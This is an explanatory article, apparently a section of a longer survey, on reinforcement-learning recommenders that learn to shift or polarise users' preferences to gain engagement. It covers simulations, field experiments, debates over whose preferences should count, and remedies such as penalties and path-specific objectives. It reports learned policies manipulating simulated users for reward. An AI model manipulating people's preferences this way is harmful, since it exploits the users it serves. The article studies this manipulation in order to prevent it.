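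### A recommender that polarises simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation in which all four premises hold. Each simulated user receives 30 political posts, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each post from the opposing side makes her more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule follows a 2018 study by Bail and others, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

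If the recommender shows this user nothing but left-wing posts, it will get an average of $30 \times 0.4 = 12$ clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing posts annoy her enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75%. Those eight get an average of 0.8 clicks and the other 22 get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Showing the right-wing posts first increases total clicks if it raises the chance above about 51%.

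A standard Q-learning algorithm found this plan without any instruction to polarise people. It mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for the first quarter of the episode, apparently to identify their politics. It then switched mainly to right-wing posts for a quarter, and to left-wing posts for the remaining half. For right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whose clicks it could not increase this way, got posts that matched their initial preferences. The policy behaved similarly with four kinds of user that were not included in its training.

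Kasirzadeh and Evans say a policy exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition separates policies that get more reward by changing users' preferences from those that change them by accident. Researchers can make the comparison only in a simulation, because they can't stop recommendations from affecting preferences on a real platform.

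The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the experiment shows that an algorithm can exploit such an effect, not that real people react this way. The incentive to tamper was also fairly weak, since a crude rule that recommended posts at random for the first third of the episode, then kept to the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because repeated training runs still settled on the tampering policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. They chose basic Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy. The deep networks that platforms use have no such guarantee, so they might not find the tampering policy.

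A platform could also polarise people on purpose. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained policies with rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate simulated users' political beliefs. He says his thesis is not meant to prove that this is happening now, or even that current systems could do it.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

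Carroll and colleagues asked whether a platform could detect such a shift before releasing a policy. Their method uses only what a platform already logs, which is the items it offered and the ones people chose:

1. Train a neural network on the logs to estimate each user's preferences from her history. A fixed formula turns those preferences into a prediction of her next choice, and training improves the prediction.
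2. Let the new policy offer a set of items to a simulated user, and draw her choice from the prediction.
3. Add that choice to her history, estimate her preferences again, and repeat.
4. Compare the preferences that develop under the new policy with those under other policies.

The researchers couldn't test this on real people, whose true preferences nobody can observe, so they created artificial users. Each kind of content is a direction on a circle, and so is each user's preference. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. A user with preference $u$ who sees a selection $s$ picks item $x$ with a probability proportional to

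$$P_s(x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u}$$

where $P_s(x)$ is the item's share of the selection. A high $\beta$ makes her choices more predictable. Her preferences gradually move towards whatever she expects to find engaging, given what the feed has been showing her.

The users start with preferences around 130°. The researchers set $\beta$ to peak at 1 for people at 80° and at 4 for people at 270°. If a feed offers every kind of content equally, average engagement per item is about 0.45 for someone at 80° and 0.86 for someone at 270°. A policy therefore gets much more engagement if it can move people to 270°.

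The network was trained on 7,500 of 10,000 logged histories, each ten steps long, and its predictions were tested on the rest. Half the histories came from a policy that chose narrow selections at random, and half from one that usually offered everything equally. The new policies could choose among six types of selection, each centred on a different kind of content.

**Safe shifts.** Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change in preferences. They name some changes that they are prepared to trust, called safe shifts, and measure how far a policy departs from them. One reference point is the user's initial preferences. Another is the preferences she would develop with a random recommender, which stands in for having no recommender at all. The distance is

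$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the item she chose under the new policy, $u_t$ is her preference at the time and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the reference preference. Suppose a user moves from 130° to 270° and then watches only content at 270°. Her engagement is a perfect 1 per item, but by her original preferences each item scores $\cos 140°$, or −0.77.

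Penalised training adds the scores under both reference preferences to ordinary engagement, with equal weight. The table gives each policy's average total per user. "Long-horizon" means trained by reinforcement learning for later rewards as well as the immediate one.

| Policy | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
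| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, trained in simulation | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Long-horizon, penalised, trained in simulation | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The first four policies trained directly on the artificial users, as if learning from live users. Planning ahead raised engagement by 31% over the myopic policy, but the users ended up choosing items that were worth nothing by their original preferences. The myopic policy shifted users in the same direction, but less.

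The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the penalised policies were trained to maximise the sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, to below the level of the ordinary myopic policy. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few companies would agree, given that Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in watch time as significant.

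The last two policies trained only on the neural network's imitation of the users. The one trained without the penalty still moved users far from what they had wanted, scoring −1.24 under their initial preferences. Training in simulation did not remove the incentive to change preferences, because the network had learned from the logs how preferences respond to recommendations. A policy trained directly on logs can have the same incentive if the logs record how people reacted to later items after seeing earlier ones.

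Training in a simulator where users' preferences are fixed would remove the incentive to change them. In Virtual Taobao, for instance, the search engine can't affect what a customer wants. But the designers would get no warning if the finished policy accidentally changed real customers' preferences.

The learned model also underestimated the harm. It predicted that the unpenalised policy trained in simulation would score +1.48 under random-feed preferences, but the true score was −1.83. It still ranked that policy below the penalised one. The task would probably be harder with real logs, since few platforms have shown people such varied selections.

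Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that a long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they acknowledge that not every real setting will have this property. They also note that real preferences depend on beliefs about the world, which may take far more data to model. Their method needs a formula for how people choose, although it still worked when the formula was moderately wrong. The preferences it estimates explain what people pick in the moment, which may differ from what they want in the long term.

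### Do real feeds change attitudes?

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice. Field experiments have since measured whether a change in ranking affects political attitudes, which is a narrower question.

Experiments that changed people's social media feeds have had different effects on their political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the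 feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democracy changed their feelings about the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Those who switched away from it did not move back by a comparable amount. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

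The results of these experiments are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much of one kind of post people saw and measured the feeling it was most likely to affect, while the other two teams replaced the whole ranking. The asymmetry on X could explain why switching an algorithm off had so little effect on Facebook, if most of the algorithm's influence had already happened. The experiments support the premise that feeds can change people by modest amounts over weeks. They don't show user tampering, because none of them tested whether a policy had learned to shift attitudes in order to earn more engagement.

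Even a lasting change in a user's behaviour may not be a change in what she wants. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) distinguishes a temporary intervention from the data it generates. Suppose a platform promotes cooking videos for two weeks and a user clicks on a few. The recommender raises its estimate of her interest and keeps showing her more cooking videos after the promotion ends, so she keeps watching more of them, though her tastes may not have changed. In the paper's model, the effect persists only if the recommender learns from users' responses during the promotion.

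### Whose preferences should count?

Measuring a shift doesn't show whether it was bad. A woman who hated opera at twenty may be grateful at forty to whoever played it to her. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual decision process so that the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which can change in response to what the system does. The designer then has to choose which state of mind should judge each step. Two of the options are

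$$U_{\text{current}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He starts out opposed to them and rates the first one −100. It turns him into a believer, so he rates each later one +100. If each step is scored by his preferences at that step, the total over ten steps is $-100 + 9 \times 100 = 800$. If leaving him alone scores 0, converting him scores higher whenever there are more than two steps.

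Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use the user's current preferences, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. This rewards the system for making the user easier to please, even though relying on current preferences sounds democratic.

Judging the system by Bob's **earlier preferences** would protect him if he was a sceptic when he started using it. If he was already a believer, the system would have to keep feeding him conspiracy theories even after he had lost interest, an effect that Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar objection to rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of the user's tastes. If a user developed an interest in politics on her own, the system would still show her very little political content.

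Judging a recommender by its users' **later preferences** can justify almost any successful persuasion. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

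**Reflective preferences**, those a person would hold after careful thought, seem the most attractive option. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues imagined a user who could consider all the available content and control how her own tastes developed. No platform can collect data from such a person, so they used a random feed instead. Even careful thought may not settle the matter. One of the 2024 examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but who would come to dislike the life if he took it up.

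We can't choose between these options by mathematics alone. If Bob's conspiracy theories were exercise videos that he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, but most people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences change. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change without having a theory of how to do so.

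A change is easier to judge when people didn't want it beforehand and regret it afterwards, because it goes against both their earlier and their later preferences. A platform could look for such cases by surveying the same people before and after several months of use.

### Myopia, penalties and path-specific objectives

If long-run rewards create the incentive, the simplest remedy is to train only for the immediate reward. A myopic policy earns no reward for changing what someone will want next week. Training this way also gives up the benefits of planning, such as choosing videos that keep a viewer from leaving early.

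Training a learner only on its immediate reward also doesn't guarantee that it will act myopically. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating loses the learner half a point now and adds a full point at the next step. A myopic learner should never cooperate, and REINFORCE with a discount of 0 passed the test. The researchers then added an outer layer of training that regularly replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but many now cooperated, because those that had cooperated scored better and were copied. Even without the outer layer, Q-learning kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

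Engineers could act as the outer layer without noticing. If they run several myopic recommenders for a month each and keep the one with the most engagement at the end, they may be selecting the one that changed its users most. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in their simulated news recommender.

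A policy can also change what users want without any incentive to do so, as the myopic policy did in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues. According to the 2024 paper, a shorter horizon removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

A penalty like the one for departing from safe shifts addresses accidental changes as well as changes that increase the system's reward. The main objection is that the baseline, a random feed, also changes what users want. In the 2022 simulation, it moved most people's preferences away from where they started. The penalty also penalizes a policy that helps someone discover an interest she would never have found through a random feed.

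*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes two caps on how far preferences may shift relative to a baseline policy, one for a single step and one for the total over a period. Someone still has to decide how large a shift to allow. When preferences can't be observed directly, the paper suggests comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. For example, after three months a platform could offer the same 20 videos to users of the new policy and users of the baseline. If 35% of the first group and 22% of the second picked a political video, the policy would have caused a shift of 13 percentage points. Giving everyone the same menu avoids mistaking a change in the recommender for a change in the user.

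Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let users' preferences change but don't reward the policy for changing them. They call part of a situation, such as a user's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Training counts only the policy's effects on the reward that don't pass through the delicate part, so it calculates the reward using the preferences the user would have had after some default action.

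Suppose a gossip clip would hold a viewer for 4 minutes tonight and a cooking video for 5. With her present tastes, she would watch for 10 minutes tomorrow, but the clip would give her a taste for gossip and raise that to 13. Ordinary long-run training scores the clip at 17 minutes (4 + 13) and the cooking video at 15 (5 + 10), so the clip wins. A path-specific objective counts 10 minutes for tomorrow in both cases, so the clip scores only 14 and the cooking video wins. If the clip held her for 6 minutes tonight, it would win under either method and still change her tastes.

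Farquhar and colleagues accept that such side effects remain. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when pulled in many directions. The experiment on X is some evidence against this, if the attitude changes it found were a by-product of ranking for engagement.

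Path-specific effects are also hard to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify them more than one step ahead, so a platform would need a model of how users' tastes develop, and that model could have the same errors as a simulator.

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest dividing the task. A model without reinforcement learning would represent the user, while reinforcement learning would serve other parties, such as content creators. This would keep some of the benefits of planning, but because creators want larger audiences, a policy that plans on their behalf could still gain by changing what viewers want.
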